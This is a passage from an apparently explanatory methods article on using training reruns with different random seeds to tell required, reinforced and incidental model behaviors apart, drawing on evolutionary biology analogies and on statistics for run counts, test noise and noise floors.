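Blount and colleagues reviewed many experiments of this kind and found that replicates are usually most alike in overall fitness, less alike in the traits that produce it, and least alike in the underlying genetic changes. They also found that replicates with similar fitness in the environment where they evolved often differ more in other environments. This is the closest biological parallel to models that behave similarly on held-out data but differently on out-of-distribution data.

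### A dispute over human anatomy

One version of the argument compares individuals within a population. Selection removes less successful variants, so a useful trait should vary less from one individual to the next than a useless one. Biologists have argued over this reasoning in the debate about why women have orgasms.

*Why Women Have Orgasms* (Puts, Dawood and Welling, 2012) favors the view that female orgasm evolved because it helped women to select mates. The other main view is that selection favored orgasm in men, and women have it only because the sexes share early development, which is also why men have nipples. Elisabeth Lloyd, a philosopher of science who defended this byproduct view in a 2005 book, argued that women's rates of orgasm during intercourse vary too widely for selection to have acted on them.

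Wallen and Lloyd (2008), in *Clitoral variability compared with penile variability supports nonadaptation of female orgasm*, looked for the same pattern in anatomy. They used the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean, to compare organs of different sizes. Clitoral length varied more than penile length. According to *Is female orgasm adaptive?* (2010), a post on the blog Denim and Tweed, they also found that vaginal length, which matters for reproduction, varied about as much as penile length.

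*Clitoral and penile size variability are not significantly different* (Lynch, 2008) used volume instead of length, and the difference in variability was no longer significant. The volume of a roughly cylindrical organ depends on its length and the square of its width, so two organs can differ in how much their lengths vary without differing in how much their volumes do. The blog post at first reported that Lynch thought female orgasm was an adaptation. Lynch replied in the comments that he had not concluded this, and that this kind of data could not settle the question because researchers could use it to reach either conclusion.

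Puts and colleagues object to the comparison because the penis also serves for urination and insemination, so selection on its size may have had nothing to do with orgasm. They also say that Wallen and Lloyd gave no evidence that the size of the penis or clitoris affects the capacity for orgasm, and that the existing evidence suggests it does not. If so, variation in size was a poor proxy for variation in orgasm.

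Measurement error could also have produced some or all of the difference. If $\sigma_e$ is the typical error and $\mu$ the average size, and the errors are independent of true size, then

$$CV_{\text{measured}}^2\approx CV_{\text{true}}^2+\left(\frac{\sigma_e}{\mu}\right)^2.$$

The average clitoral length was 16 percent of the average penile length, so a measurement error equal to 4 percent of the average penile length would equal 25 percent of the average clitoral length. If both lengths had a true coefficient of variation of 20 percent, errors of that size would make the measured coefficients about 20 percent for penile length and 32 percent for clitoral length. These error sizes are hypothetical, but the two sets of measurements came from different studies, and neither study reported how reliable its measurements were.

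Comparing behaviors across training runs raises the same difficulties. BERT's accuracy on passives had a mean and standard deviation of 1 percent each, while its accuracy on the subject-object swaps had a mean of 19 percent and a standard deviation of 17. The coefficient of variation is higher for passives, but it is higher for the swaps if the researcher counts wrong answers instead of right ones. A suitable comparison behavior would be one that the objective clearly requires, measured on the same scale and with about the same amount of noise.

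### The nipple test

Kelly, Dubbs and colleagues (2018), in *Male and Female Nipples as a Test Case*, tested the assumption behind this line of argument, that useful traits vary less. Everyone in the dispute agrees that female nipples have a function and that male nipples are a byproduct, so if the assumption is right, female nipples should vary less in size than male nipples.

The experimenters had 30 women and 33 men scan their bare chests on a flatbed scanner, and two people independently traced the area of the nipple and areola. The coefficient of variation of this area was 42 percent for women and 27 percent for men, or 38 and 25 percent after adjusting for bust or chest size. The two tracers agreed almost perfectly, and because male nipples were much smaller on average, tracing error should exaggerate the variation in men rather than women.

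Kelly and colleagues conclude that biologists should disregard Wallen and Lloyd's evidence. The single comparison, in a small sample of students, shows that the premise fails in the case that supporters of the byproduct view use as their analogy, but it cannot show that variation is never informative. Kelly and colleagues also cite earlier work in which traits presumably under strong selection, such as fertility and lifespan, varied more than body measurements. Puts and colleagues note that a trait can vary because it responds to circumstances, even if selection has made everyone respond in the same way.

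Another test in this debate does not depend on comparing amounts of variation. If female orgasm is a byproduct of male orgasm, the same genes should influence both, and men who reach orgasm easily should tend to have sisters who do too. Zietsch and Santtila looked for this correlation in a large sample of twins and other siblings and did not find it, as Puts and colleagues report. But they had asked women how often and how easily they reached orgasm, and men how quickly they ejaculated. Wallen complained that this compared apples to oranges, according to Popular Science's *What Is the Point of the Female Orgasm?*

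Puts and colleagues note that if selection on men was strong enough, everyone might now carry the relevant genes, leaving no variation to correlate. The same could happen with seeds. A researcher who thinks an odd behavior is a byproduct of some useful skill can check whether runs with more of the skill show more of the behavior. But if every run has the skill to the same degree, the lack of a correlation isn't evidence against the byproduct explanation.

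### The argument as a matter of probability

Since the first premise holds only to a degree, it is more useful to ask how much a wide spread should change someone's mind. Bayes' theorem gives the answer. Let $W$ be the observation of a wide spread, by some standard fixed in advance, and let $H_i$ be one of the three statuses that a behavior can have. Then

$$P(H_i\mid W)=\frac{P(W\mid H_i)\,P(H_i)}{\sum_j P(W\mid H_j)\,P(H_j)}.$$

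The table gives a worked example. The inputs in its second and third columns were assumed for illustration rather than estimated from experiments.

| Status of the behavior | Assumed prior probability | Assumed chance of a wide spread | Probability after a wide spread | Probability after a narrow spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required | 1/3 | 0.05 | 4% | 51% |
| Reinforced | 1/3 | 0.60 | 52% | 22% |
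| Byproduct | 1/3 | 0.50 | 43% | 27% |

A required behavior has a small chance of varying widely across seeds because some runs may fail to reach a good solution, or the measurements may be noisy. For a reinforced behavior, the chance is well below 1 because the architecture may lead most runs to that behavior, or most to its rival. A byproduct will probably appear in every run if it comes from the architecture, but will probably vary if it comes from the initial weights or the order of the examples.

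Observing a wide spread across seeds lowers the probability that the behavior is required from 33 to 4 percent, but raises the probability that it is a byproduct only from 33 to 43 percent. With these inputs, someone who took a wide spread as proof of a byproduct would be wrong 57 percent of the time.

Even the small rise depends on the assumptions. A wide spread makes a byproduct more likely only if byproducts vary widely more often than other behaviors do. Here the average chance of a wide spread for the other two kinds of behavior is 0.325. If the chance for byproducts were 0.2 instead of 0.5, a wide spread would lower the probability of a byproduct to 24 percent. The case against a required behavior depends much less on the assumptions. Someone who began 80 percent sure that the behavior was required, with the rest split evenly, would be only 27 percent sure after seeing a wide spread.

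A narrow spread is weaker evidence. In the example, the probability that the behavior is required rises to only 51 percent.

The ten runs trained on red squares and blue circles show why a wide spread is strong evidence that training did not require a behavior. Four of them called a blue square A, which means they reached zero loss without the color rule, so training did not require that rule. But the color rule and the answer B vary together from run to run, so the spread does not show which of them training acted on.

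### Where the analogy breaks

Each flask in the glucose experiment held up to about 500 million bacteria. Mutations arose at random, and bacteria with helpful ones outgrew the rest. A training run has only one network, and gradient descent, the usual training method, calculates each helpful change to it, so the change doesn't have to arise at random.

This affects what it means to say that selection favored a trait. In a flask, it means that bacteria with the trait outgrew others in the same flask that lacked it. In a training run, the comparison is with networks that training might have produced but didn't. Rerunning training with different seeds is useful partly because it produces some of these alternatives, so a researcher can measure their loss and behavior.

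Runs also do not compete with one another. Selection can reduce variation among people because those with less successful variants leave fewer descendants, but a run that performs poorly has no effect on the others. The argument about human anatomy therefore applies poorly to training runs, except for its lessons about measurement. If a developer trains several models and releases only the best, the developer is selecting among runs.

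Evolution and training may also differ in what happens to useless traits. Puts and colleagues note that selection and random genetic change tend to shrink traits with no function, such as the eyes of cave-dwelling animals. In plain gradient descent, a weight that has no effect on the loss stays at its starting value, so a useless feature of the starting network can survive training unchanged. Many training procedures, however, also use weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights.

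Finally, the glucose populations all began from the same strain, so almost any difference between them arose during the experiment. When a network is trained from scratch, new initial weights are like a different founder, and a new order of examples is like the luck of which mutations arise first. Travisano and colleagues could separate the effects of history and chance because they started three populations from each of 12 founders. D'Amour and colleagues used the same design with their five pretrained copies of BERT. A researcher who changes both the initial weights and the order of examples with each new seed will see only their combined effect.

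## Planning the reruns: what to vary, what to hold fixed, and how many

A researcher who has seen an odd behavior in one model must decide what the reruns will share with the original run. Anything all the runs share could be the reason they behave alike, so reruns test only the effect of what varies between them.

### Sources of randomness

Pretraining and fine-tuning both involve random choices. Pretraining starts from random weights, fine-tuning often adds a few new random weights, and each stage shuffles its own data. Either stage may also use dropout, which switches off a random subset of the network's units at each step. Hardware can introduce randomness that no seed controls. Graphics processors may add the same numbers in a different order each time, and because each sum is rounded, the totals can differ in the last digit.

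| What changes between runs | What the runs still share | What the reruns can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware rounding | Initial weights, data order, dropout | Whether tiny disturbances can change the behavior |
| Data order | Initial weights | Whether these initial weights always lead to the behavior |
| All fine-tuning randomness | The pretrained model | Whether fine-tuning this pretrained model always leads to the behavior |
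| All randomness in both stages | Architecture, data, objective | Whether the whole procedure always leads to the behavior |

Many researchers vary only the fine-tuning seed because pretraining is expensive. If twenty fine-tuned models all show the behavior, the fine-tuning objective may require it, or the pretrained model may already have had it. More fine-tuning runs will not distinguish these explanations. In *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, Picard (2021) found that accuracy on ImageNet, a large image dataset, varied by only about half a point across 50 seeds. Picard thinks this understates the true variability because every run started from the same pretrained network.

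### What pretraining seeds add

For *The MultiBERTs* (2021), Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues pretrained BERT 25 times with different initial weights and data orders, and released all the models. Each run took about four and a half days on 16 of Google's TPU chips. To test for gender bias, they froze each model, trained a small classifier on top of it to work out whom a pronoun refers to, and applied the classifier to Winogender, a set of 720 sentences about 60 occupations. They measured bias as the correlation, across occupations, between how strongly the classifier linked an occupation with one gender and that occupation's actual gender balance. Accuracy was similar across pretraining seeds, at 62.6 percent with a standard deviation of 1.2 points, but the bias correlation ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7.

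Some of that range could have come from training the classifier, so Sellam and colleagues trained five classifiers on each pretrained model and averaged their scores. The 25 averages had a standard deviation of 0.11. The researchers then drew random sets of five scores from the whole collection, regardless of pretrained model. The averages of these sets had a standard deviation of only 0.05, so luck in training the classifiers could not explain the differences between the pretrained models.

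These two figures also give a rough idea of how much pretraining contributed. If $\sigma_P^2$ is the variance due to the pretraining seed and $\sigma_F^2$ the variance due to classifier training, then

$$\frac{\text{variance of the real averages}}{\text{variance of the random averages}}=\frac{\sigma_P^2+\sigma_F^2/5}{(\sigma_P^2+\sigma_F^2)/5}.$$

This ratio is 1 if pretraining makes no difference and 5 if it accounts for all the variation. The reported figures give $(0.11/0.05)^2$, or about 4.8. Rounding makes that imprecise, but most of the variation clearly came from pretraining.

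Pretraining seeds also affected answers on HANS. On the pairs where the shortcuts fail, two fine-tuned copies of the same pretrained model gave the same answer 88 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent for copies of different pretrained models.

Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, used many more pretraining seeds in an artificial setting. They pretrained 278 small language models on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The text identified each city only by a code, so the models had to infer the map. Yang and Park then fine-tuned each model to calculate the angle between two lines joining pairs of cities. The four cities in each fine-tuning example were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere, while the test questions mixed the two groups. Accuracy on the test questions ranged from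 7 to 50 percent, even though the final pretraining losses were all within 5 percent of one another.

To compare the two stages, Yang and Park fine-tuned 43 of these pretrained models, chosen at random, with ten seeds each. The pretraining seed accounted for 74 percent of the variance in accuracy on mixed questions. The models seem to have differed in accuracy mainly because their internal maps of the cities differed. In a separate version of the experiment, giving models the true coordinates throughout training raised average accuracy from 17 to 90 percent, while giving them shuffled coordinates did not help.

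### Which source matters most

Researchers disagree about whether initial weights or data order matters more. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, cites two studies in which initial weights mattered more and one in which data order did. Summers and Dinneen changed a single bit of the initial weights and found that the resulting models disagreed as much as models trained with different seeds. Jordan replicated this result but found that it depended on the length of training.

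If such a small change can have the full effect, the sources of randomness do not make separate contributions that add up to the total. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports results consistent with this, from groups of five 300-million-parameter language models. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0076 when only the initial weights changed, 0.0072 when only the data order changed, and 0.0082 when both did. Independent contributions would have combined to $\sqrt{0.0076^2+0.0072^2}$, or about 0.0105.

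Five models per group are too few to be sure, but *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* describes a much larger experiment with a similar result. The researchers fine-tuned BERT with every combination of 25 sets of classifier weights and 25 data orders. On a small entailment task, the standard deviation of accuracy was 6.9 points overall, and it was nearly as large among runs with the same classifier weights (6.6 points) or the same data order (6.7 points).

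Those figures are for in-distribution performance. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) reports that data order and initial weights affected out-of-distribution accuracy about equally, and that in the most extreme case changing just one of them shifted accuracy by more than 90 percentage points.

The sources can also interact. Yang and Park paired the initial weights from each of ten runs with the data order from each, giving 100 models. A run's original score barely predicted how well its initial weights did with other data orders, or how well its data order did with other initial weights. *The FID Lottery* (2026), a study of image generators, also found that the same initial weights could be among the best with one draw of the other random choices and among the worst with another. It warns that varying one source at a time understates the full spread.

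A researcher who wants to know whether an objective requires a behavior should therefore change every source of randomness at once. Varying them separately only helps to find out where the variation comes from, and it takes many runs. The 2026 blog post *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32i* tried this with a language model of 163 million parameters. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.012 when only the initial weights changed and 0.009 when only the randomness during training changed. The post concludes that initial weights matter more, but each group had only three runs. The ratio of the variances was about 1.9, and with so few runs it would have to exceed 19 to be significant at the 5 percent level.

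In the same post, two runs with the same seed, on different machines more than a month apart, produced exactly the same weights. Rounding and unseeded random choices had evidently not affected the result, so any difference between runs with different seeds must have come from the seeds.

A new seed does not always change everything it is supposed to. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, the seed controlled the initial weights and dropout but was never passed to the program that shuffled the data, so all three runs in each group saw the examples in the same order. Printing the first few training examples of each run would catch this mistake.

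### What to hold fixed

Every run should use the same training examples, loss, and hyperparameters. Hyperparameters are settings the researcher chooses, such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each weight update. If the seed also changes the training examples, as it did in Ramanauskas and Şimşek's mazes, two runs may behave differently because their data supported different rules. The effect of the data is worth studying, but it is a separate question from whether one fixed objective requires the behavior.

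A poorly chosen learning rate can itself cause variation between runs. When Jordan raised the learning rate for an image classifier, large, genuine differences in quality between runs appeared at the same point that accuracy began to fall. A wide spread at such a learning rate might disappear with better tuning.

The stopping point also affects how much runs differ and how they are classified. Jordan trained the classifier 60,000 times at each of several lengths, and the standard deviation of test accuracy fell from 0.56 points after four epochs to 0.15 after 64. In Picard's experiments, the spread stopped shrinking once accuracy had leveled off, so the stopping point may matter little for in-distribution accuracy after that. But out-of-distribution behavior can keep changing, as the fluctuating HANS scores showed. Yang and Park scored each run by its highest accuracy on the mixed questions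 during fine-tuning, and classed runs that reached 30 to 40 percent as good. Two of these runs had fallen to between 25 and 27 percent by the end, so their final accuracy would have put them in a lower class.

Researchers should choose a stopping rule before they measure the behavior and apply it to every run. Picking the checkpoint (a saved copy of the model from partway through training) where the behavior is strongest would exaggerate how common it is.

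### Matching runs on loss

The runs being compared should have about the same training loss, because a run that lacks the behavior must also have reached a good solution to count as evidence that training did not require the behavior. Similar test accuracy is not enough, because accuracy depends only on whether answers are right or wrong, while the loss usually also depends on the model's confidence.

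The earlier case with one blue square, labeled A, in every 10,000 training pictures shows how much accuracy can miss. A network with the shape rule gives every correct answer a probability of 99.99 percent. A network with the color rule does the same on the ordinary pictures but gives the blue square's correct label a probability of only 1 percent. With the usual loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, the averages are approximately

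$$L_{\text{shape}}\approx 0.0001,\qquad L_{\text{color}}\approx 0.0001+\frac{-\ln 0.01}{10{,}000}\approx 0.00056.$$

The color network's loss is more than five times the shape network's, though its accuracy is only 0.01 percentage points lower. On a test set of a few thousand pictures, the two networks would probably get the same score. Someone who matched them on test accuracy would conclude that the objective did not favor shape over color, when it did slightly.

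Yang and Park checked whether differences in pretraining loss explained the spread in their results. Runs with lower loss tended to do better on mixed questions, but loss accounted for only 17 percent of the variance. They then fine-tuned 266 of the models from the point where each first reached the same loss on held-out pretraining text, to within about half a percent. Accuracy on mixed questions still ranged from 8 to 45 percent.

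However, some runs needed nearly three times as many steps as others to reach that loss, and the faster ones did slightly better. Comparing runs both at equal loss and after equal numbers of steps shows whether differences in loss or training length explain the spread. For a behavior that appears after fine-tuning, the fine-tuning loss should also match, which Yang and Park did not ensure in this test.

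Some runs fail altogether. In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, some runs on the three smaller datasets scored about as well as always guessing the most common label. These runs provide no evidence about whether good solutions need the behavior. A researcher can exclude them with a limit on training loss, provided that they set the limit before looking at the behavior and report how many runs they excluded.

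### How many runs

Suppose that a fraction $p$ of all possible runs would show a behavior, and that the runs are independent. The chance that none of $n$ runs shows it is $(1-p)^n$. To have at least a 95 percent chance of seeing the behavior, a researcher needs this to be no more than 0.05. Taking logarithms gives

$$n\geq\frac{\ln(0.05)}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

To have a 95 percent chance of seeing a behavior at least once, you need five runs if it appears in half of all runs, 29 if it appears in 10 percent, and 299 if it appears in 1 percent. When the behavior appears in a small fraction $p$ of runs, the number needed is close to $3/p$. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found one agent in 512 with a preference that no other agent had. A behavior with that frequency would require 1,533 runs.

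Thousands of runs are practical only for small models. Picard trained 10,000 small image classifiers on one processor in about 83 hours, at 30 seconds each. Pretraining BERT 299 times would take more than half a million TPU-hours at the rate Sellam and colleagues report.

The same formula shows how little a few agreeing runs prove. If $n$ runs all show the behavior, the largest fraction of runs that could lack it, at 95 percent confidence, is

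$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

| Runs that all agree | Share of runs that could still differ |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |

Some studies of emergent misalignment (broadly harmful behavior after narrow fine-tuning) use only two runs. Even if both show a behavior, most runs could thus still lack it. The run that prompted the investigation should not count toward the total, because researchers chose it for having the behavior. If they then do one rerun and it shows the same behavior, they have a sample of one, and up to 95 percent of runs could still differ.

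One run that lacks a behavior and has an equally good loss is enough to show that the behavior is not required, if the measurement is reliable. A sensible plan is to start with five new runs and continue only if they all agree. Estimating how common the behavior is takes more runs. If six of ten runs label a blue square B, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true share is 26 to 88 percent.

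These calculations assume independent runs, and fine-tunings of the same pretrained model are not independent. The hundred BERT models that all failed on passives came from one pretrained model, so the upper limit they imply, a 3 percent success rate, applies only to further fine-tunings of that model. If the pretraining seed determines the behavior, twenty fine-tunings of each of five pretrained models amount to five independent runs. Even if all five agree, up to 45 percent of pretraining runs could still differ.

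More pretrained models also give a better estimate of a behavior's average strength. With $a$ pretrained models and $b$ fine-tunings of each, the standard error of the average, meaning its typical error, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_P^2}{a}+\frac{\sigma_F^2}{ab}}.$$

In Yang and Park's random sample, $\sigma_P$ was 3.6 percentage points and $\sigma_F$ was 2.1. A hundred fine-tunings would give a standard error of about 3.6 points if they all came from one pretrained model, 1.6 if they came from five, and 0.7 if they came from 25. Public sets of pretrained models, such as the MultiBERTs and PolyPythias, let researchers use the last design even if they could not pretrain 25 models themselves.

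The number of test questions matters as well. Sellam and colleagues compared two ways of reducing gender bias using training text with swapped pronouns. One way gave a bias correlation 0.064 lower than the other. The difference looked significant when they allowed only for the choice of pretraining seeds ($P = 0.005$), but not when they also allowed for the choice of the 60 occupations ($P = 0.132$). More seeds would not have removed the uncertainty from testing only 60 occupations.

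## Measuring the spread and comparing it with a changed objective

A short test makes runs look more different than they are. If two runs are equally good overall but make mistakes on different questions, one will usually score higher on a given set of questions by luck. The measured spread therefore includes both real differences between runs and test noise, and only the real differences are evidence about training.

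### Real differences and test noise

Jordan distinguishes a network's accuracy on a test set from its accuracy on the whole distribution from which the test set was drawn. To check whether lucky seeds produce better networks, he split the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a standard image dataset, into two halves and scored 60,000 networks on both. After only four epochs of training, networks that did well on one half also tended to do well on the other. After 64 epochs, this correlation had almost vanished. Networks in the top quarter on one half beat the average on the other half by only 0.02 percentage points, although the luckiest and unluckiest networks were 1.4 points apart on the full test set.

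Anyone can run the same check on a behavior by scoring each run separately on the odd-numbered and even-numbered questions. Jordan also gives a formula for the size of the real differences. With $A$ again standing for a run's accuracy on $N$ questions and $x_i$ for its result on question $i$ (1 if right, 0 if wrong), the estimated variance of true accuracy across runs is

$$\hat\sigma^2_{\text{real}}=\frac{N}{N-1}\left(\operatorname{Var}(A)-\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_i \operatorname{Var}(x_i)\right).$$

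The subtraction leaves only the variance from answers varying together, which Zhou and colleagues found to be the larger part on HANS. If a fraction $p_i$ of runs gets question $i$ right, $\operatorname{Var}(x_i)$ is about $p_i(1-p_i)$. With few runs, the estimate can be negative, in which case the data show no real differences.

Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on MRPC, where the task is to judge whether two sentences are paraphrases. The last column is calculated from the squares of the other two.

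| Model | Standard deviation on the test set | Estimated real standard deviation | Share of variance that is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.80 points | 0.21 points | 7% |
| BERT-large | 2.24 points | 2.08 points | 86% |

Test noise contributes about 0.8 points in both rows, since both models were evaluated on the same test set. It accounts for nearly all of the spread across BERT-base runs. The top 15 percent of BERT-base runs on the validation set scored only 0.09 points above average on the test set, so choosing the best seed by validation score would barely improve test performance. The BERT-large runs did differ in quality.

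For the subject-object swaps in HANS, the correction hardly matters. With 1,000 swaps, test noise accounts for at most 1.2 points of the standard deviation of 17 that McCoy and colleagues observed. Variances subtract, so the real standard deviation is at least

$$\sqrt{17^2-1.2^2}\approx 16.96\text{ points}.$$

The "underlying distribution" here is only whatever sentences the swap template can produce. A different template might give a different spread.

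Jordan found the same contrast between familiar and unfamiliar data in image networks. Across 1,000 networks trained on ImageNet, the real standard deviation was 0.034 points on the usual validation images and 0.257 points on a test set of sketches. He does not know why the real differences grow when the test data are unlike the training data.

Jordan's work also gives a shortcut for two-answer tasks, where the variance due to test noise is roughly the error rate divided by $2N$. The shortcut requires the runs to be calibrated as a group, so that among questions where 70 percent of runs give some answer, that answer is right about 70 percent of the time. This held well enough for the formula to predict the noise accurately on hundreds of image tasks, but it's a bad assumption out of distribution. On the HANS passives, where nearly all the runs agree on the wrong answer, the shortcut would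 predict a standard deviation of 2.2 points from noise alone, but the observed figure was 1.

### Plotting every run

A standard deviation also leaves out the shape of the distribution. If half of a hundred runs score 30 percent on a test and the other half score 64 percent, the mean is 47 percent and the standard deviation is 17 points. A single broad hump of scores centered on 47 percent can have the same standard deviation, but it would need a different explanation.

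If the scores form two clusters, no run scores near the average. Each run has probably learned one of two rules, and the next step is to find out what the rules are and what determines which one a run learns. A broad hump suggests that each run relies on a mixture of rules, or that many small random differences in training each change the score a little. A third common pattern is a tight group with one or two runs far below it, which usually means that the low runs went wrong in some specific way.

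*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes the hundred BERT models as two groups, one that generalizes and uses syntax and one that relies on something like a bag of words. The scores on swaps don't fit two tight groups at the extremes. If every run had scored either 0 or 66 percent, with the same mean of 19, the standard deviation would have been about 30. It was 17, so many runs must have scored somewhere in between. The runs could still form two broad, overlapping groups, but splitting the scores in two is not evidence of clusters, because a researcher can split any set of scores that way.

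The simplest remedy is to plot each run as its own dot. Five runs are rarely enough to tell two clusters from one, and even twenty may leave some doubt. It helps to plot the runs again using a second, unrelated set of questions about the same behavior. If each run falls on the same side of a gap both times, the clusters are probably real.

### Regressing the behavior on training loss

Once the researcher knows that the runs really differ, the next thing to ask is whether the runs with more of the behavior also did better on the training objective. A linear regression gives a rough answer. For each run $r$, let $B_r$ be the strength of the behavior and $L_r$ the final training loss, and fit

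$$B_r=a+b\,L_r+e_r,$$

where $e_r$ is whatever the loss does not explain.

If $b$ is negative, runs with lower loss show more of the behavior. Training may have favored the behavior, or it may accompany something else that training favored, as large cells probably did in the *E. coli* populations. The slope can also be negative because some runs got further in training. If $b$ is positive, the behavior is more common in runs that fit the data less well, and better training might remove it.

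A slope near zero is harder to interpret because it can come from a byproduct with no effect on the loss or from a reinforced behavior whose rival works equally well. Among the networks that learned to sort red squares from blue circles, the color rule and the shape rule both reach zero loss, so there is no variation in loss to regress on.

*Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) provides data for such a regression. It reports agents that differed only in seed and had similar training scores, but whose success in evaluation ranged from about 26 to 67 percent. For 15 of the agents, regressing evaluation success on average training score gives a slope of 1.07, and training score explains 20 percent of the variance. Higher scores are better in reinforcement learning, so a positive slope here corresponds to a negative slope in a regression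 on loss.

This apparent modest link depends heavily on one agent, which had both the lowest training score (0.27) and the lowest evaluation success of the 15. Without that agent, training score explains only 4 percent of the variance in evaluation success. With it, the 95 percent confidence interval for the slope still includes zero, running from about −0.2 to 2.3. Differences in how well the agents trained don't explain most of the spread in evaluation success.

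The lack of a slope is only weak evidence that training didn't select for a behavior when the behavior could have only a small effect on the loss. In the earlier case with one blue square in every 10,000 training pictures, the color rule raises the average loss by 0.00046. If half the runs learn each rule, and unrelated differences between runs give the loss a standard deviation of 0.001, a researcher would need about 150 runs for an 80 percent chance of detecting the link between rule and loss, even though training does favor the shape rule.

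It is much easier to look at the few training examples on which the rules disagree. The loss on the blue square is about 4.6 for the color network and 0.0001 for the shape network, so two runs would be enough to notice the difference. For BERT, the equivalent would be the loss on the 261 MNLI pairs that contradict the overlap heuristic.

### Seeds as the control group

A regression relies on differences in loss that happen to arise. An experimenter can instead change the objective deliberately and see whether the behavior changes. If it does, the objective has some influence on the behavior, however widely the runs vary. But any two runs will differ somewhat, so the experimenter first needs to measure the noise floor, which is how much runs differ when only the seed changes.

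Suppose a behavior appears in 0.28 of a model's answers on average under one objective and 0.40 under another, with a standard deviation of 0.12 across seeds in both cases. If a researcher trains one model under each objective, the difference between the two runs has a standard deviation of $0.12\sqrt{2}$, or 0.17, which is larger than the true difference of 0.12. The two runs will be in the wrong order 24 percent of the time. If the objectives had no effect, a gap of 0.12 or more would still appear in 48 percent of such comparisons.

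More runs bring the noise down. To detect a difference $\Delta$ with 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of a result significant at the 5 percent level, the number of runs needed per objective is roughly

$$n\approx 2\left(\frac{(1.96+0.84)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2.$$

Here $\sigma$ and $\Delta$ are both 0.12, so $n$ is about 16.

| Runs per objective | Chance of a significant result | Chance that the averages come out in the wrong order |
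|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 24% |
| 3 | 23% | 11% |
| 5 | 35% | 6% |
| 10 | 61% | 1% |
| 16 | 81% | 0.2% |

These figures assume the researcher already knows the standard deviation. A researcher who has to estimate it from the same runs needs 17 runs per objective, and cannot estimate it at all with only one run per objective.

The same example shows how much of the variation the objective explains. With equal numbers of runs, each objective's mean lies 0.06 from the overall mean, so the share is

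$$\frac{0.06^2}{0.06^2+0.12^2}=\frac{0.0036}{0.0180}=20\%.$$

The other 80 percent comes from the seed. Travisano and colleagues divided the variation in their bacteria in a similar way. The objective does affect the average, but knowing it helps little in predicting what a single run will do.

A variance share is easy to misread because it depends on how different the objectives are and because small samples inflate it. If the means had been 0.36 apart instead of 0.12, the share would be 69 percent with the same variation between seeds. With three runs under each of two objectives that do not differ, the objective's share would average 20 percent by chance alone. With 16 runs under each, it would average about 3 percent.

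### A noise floor larger than every effect

In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned language models to reason in Greek. They spent weeks comparing training data and recipes by their scores on 1,000 test questions before measuring the variation across seeds. They then retrained one version of a 36-billion-parameter Qwen model, changing only the seed. The three runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a range of 7.7 points. That range was larger than any difference they had been interpreting, and they withdrew five conclusions.

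Kirouane and Petrocheilos estimate that training noise is roughly twice the benchmark's sampling error of ±3.4 points, but they don't say which measure of training noise they mean. The range is 2.3 times the sampling error, while the standard deviation, 4.4 points, is only 1.3 times the sampling error. If ±3.4 is a 95 percent margin, as such figures usually are, the matching margin for training noise is about ±8.6, or 2.5 times as large.

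None of these ratios is precise, because a standard deviation estimated from only three runs is very uncertain. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculate a 95 percent interval of 2.3 to 27.7 points for their standard deviation. Ten runs with the same standard deviation would have narrowed the interval to about 3 to 8 points.

The comparison probably understates the problem. Sampling error measures how far a score might move with a different set of 1,000 questions. All three runs answered the same questions, so an unusually hard set would have lowered every score. Jordan's test noise excludes this shared effect, so it is better suited to comparing runs, and it is normally smaller than sampling error.

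Two of the three runs scored near 76, and the third scored far lower. The low run failed to give its answer in the requested format 41 percent of the time, compared with 10 and 3 percent for the others, and it did much worse on logic questions. Elsewhere in the study, changing the seed cut one model's success on logic questions whose answer was "true" from 84.7 to 17.3 percent, without affecting its success on questions with other answers. Kirouane and Petrocheilos attribute the drop to the model answering "unknown" instead of "true," not to a loss of reasoning ability.

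Other behaviors varied little between runs. All three runs reasoned in Greek essentially all the time, and their typical reasoning was 132, 148 and 152 words long. A noise floor is therefore specific to one measure of one behavior, and a researcher can't apply it to another measure on the same model.

One accuracy effect was still statistically significant, a 6.9-point difference between two training recipes compared across 15 separately trained models ($P=0.0008$). The difference is smaller than the 7.7-point range between seeds, but an average over many runs can be reliable even when a difference between two runs is not. Kirouane and Petrocheilos estimated that they would need about 11 seeds per version for 90 percent power to detect the largest of their single-run effects, 6.3 points, and about 40 to detect an effect of 3.2 points. They did not have the resources for either.

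*Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) compares two objectives for training a language model to decide when to speak in a group conversation. One version earned reward only for correct decisions, while the other also earned a bonus when its written reasoning affected the decision. On a scale from 0 to 1, the versions scored 0.520 and 0.549, and the model they started from scored 0.536. Repeated runs of a single objective varied by at least as much, so Mendi and Bent treat the three as indistinguishable. With only one run of each, they could easily have reported that rewarding faithful reasoning also improves decisions.

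### Differences between training pipelines

Reinforcement-learning researchers have begun to vary the whole training pipeline, meaning the sequence of goals and environments an agent trains on. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 298 agents to find objects of a particular color and shape in mazes. Some agents had one goal throughout, and others switched to a new goal halfway. Brown and Young then placed each agent in mazes with two objects, using 276 pairings, and recorded which object it reached first. For most pairings, training had never rewarded choosing one object over the other.

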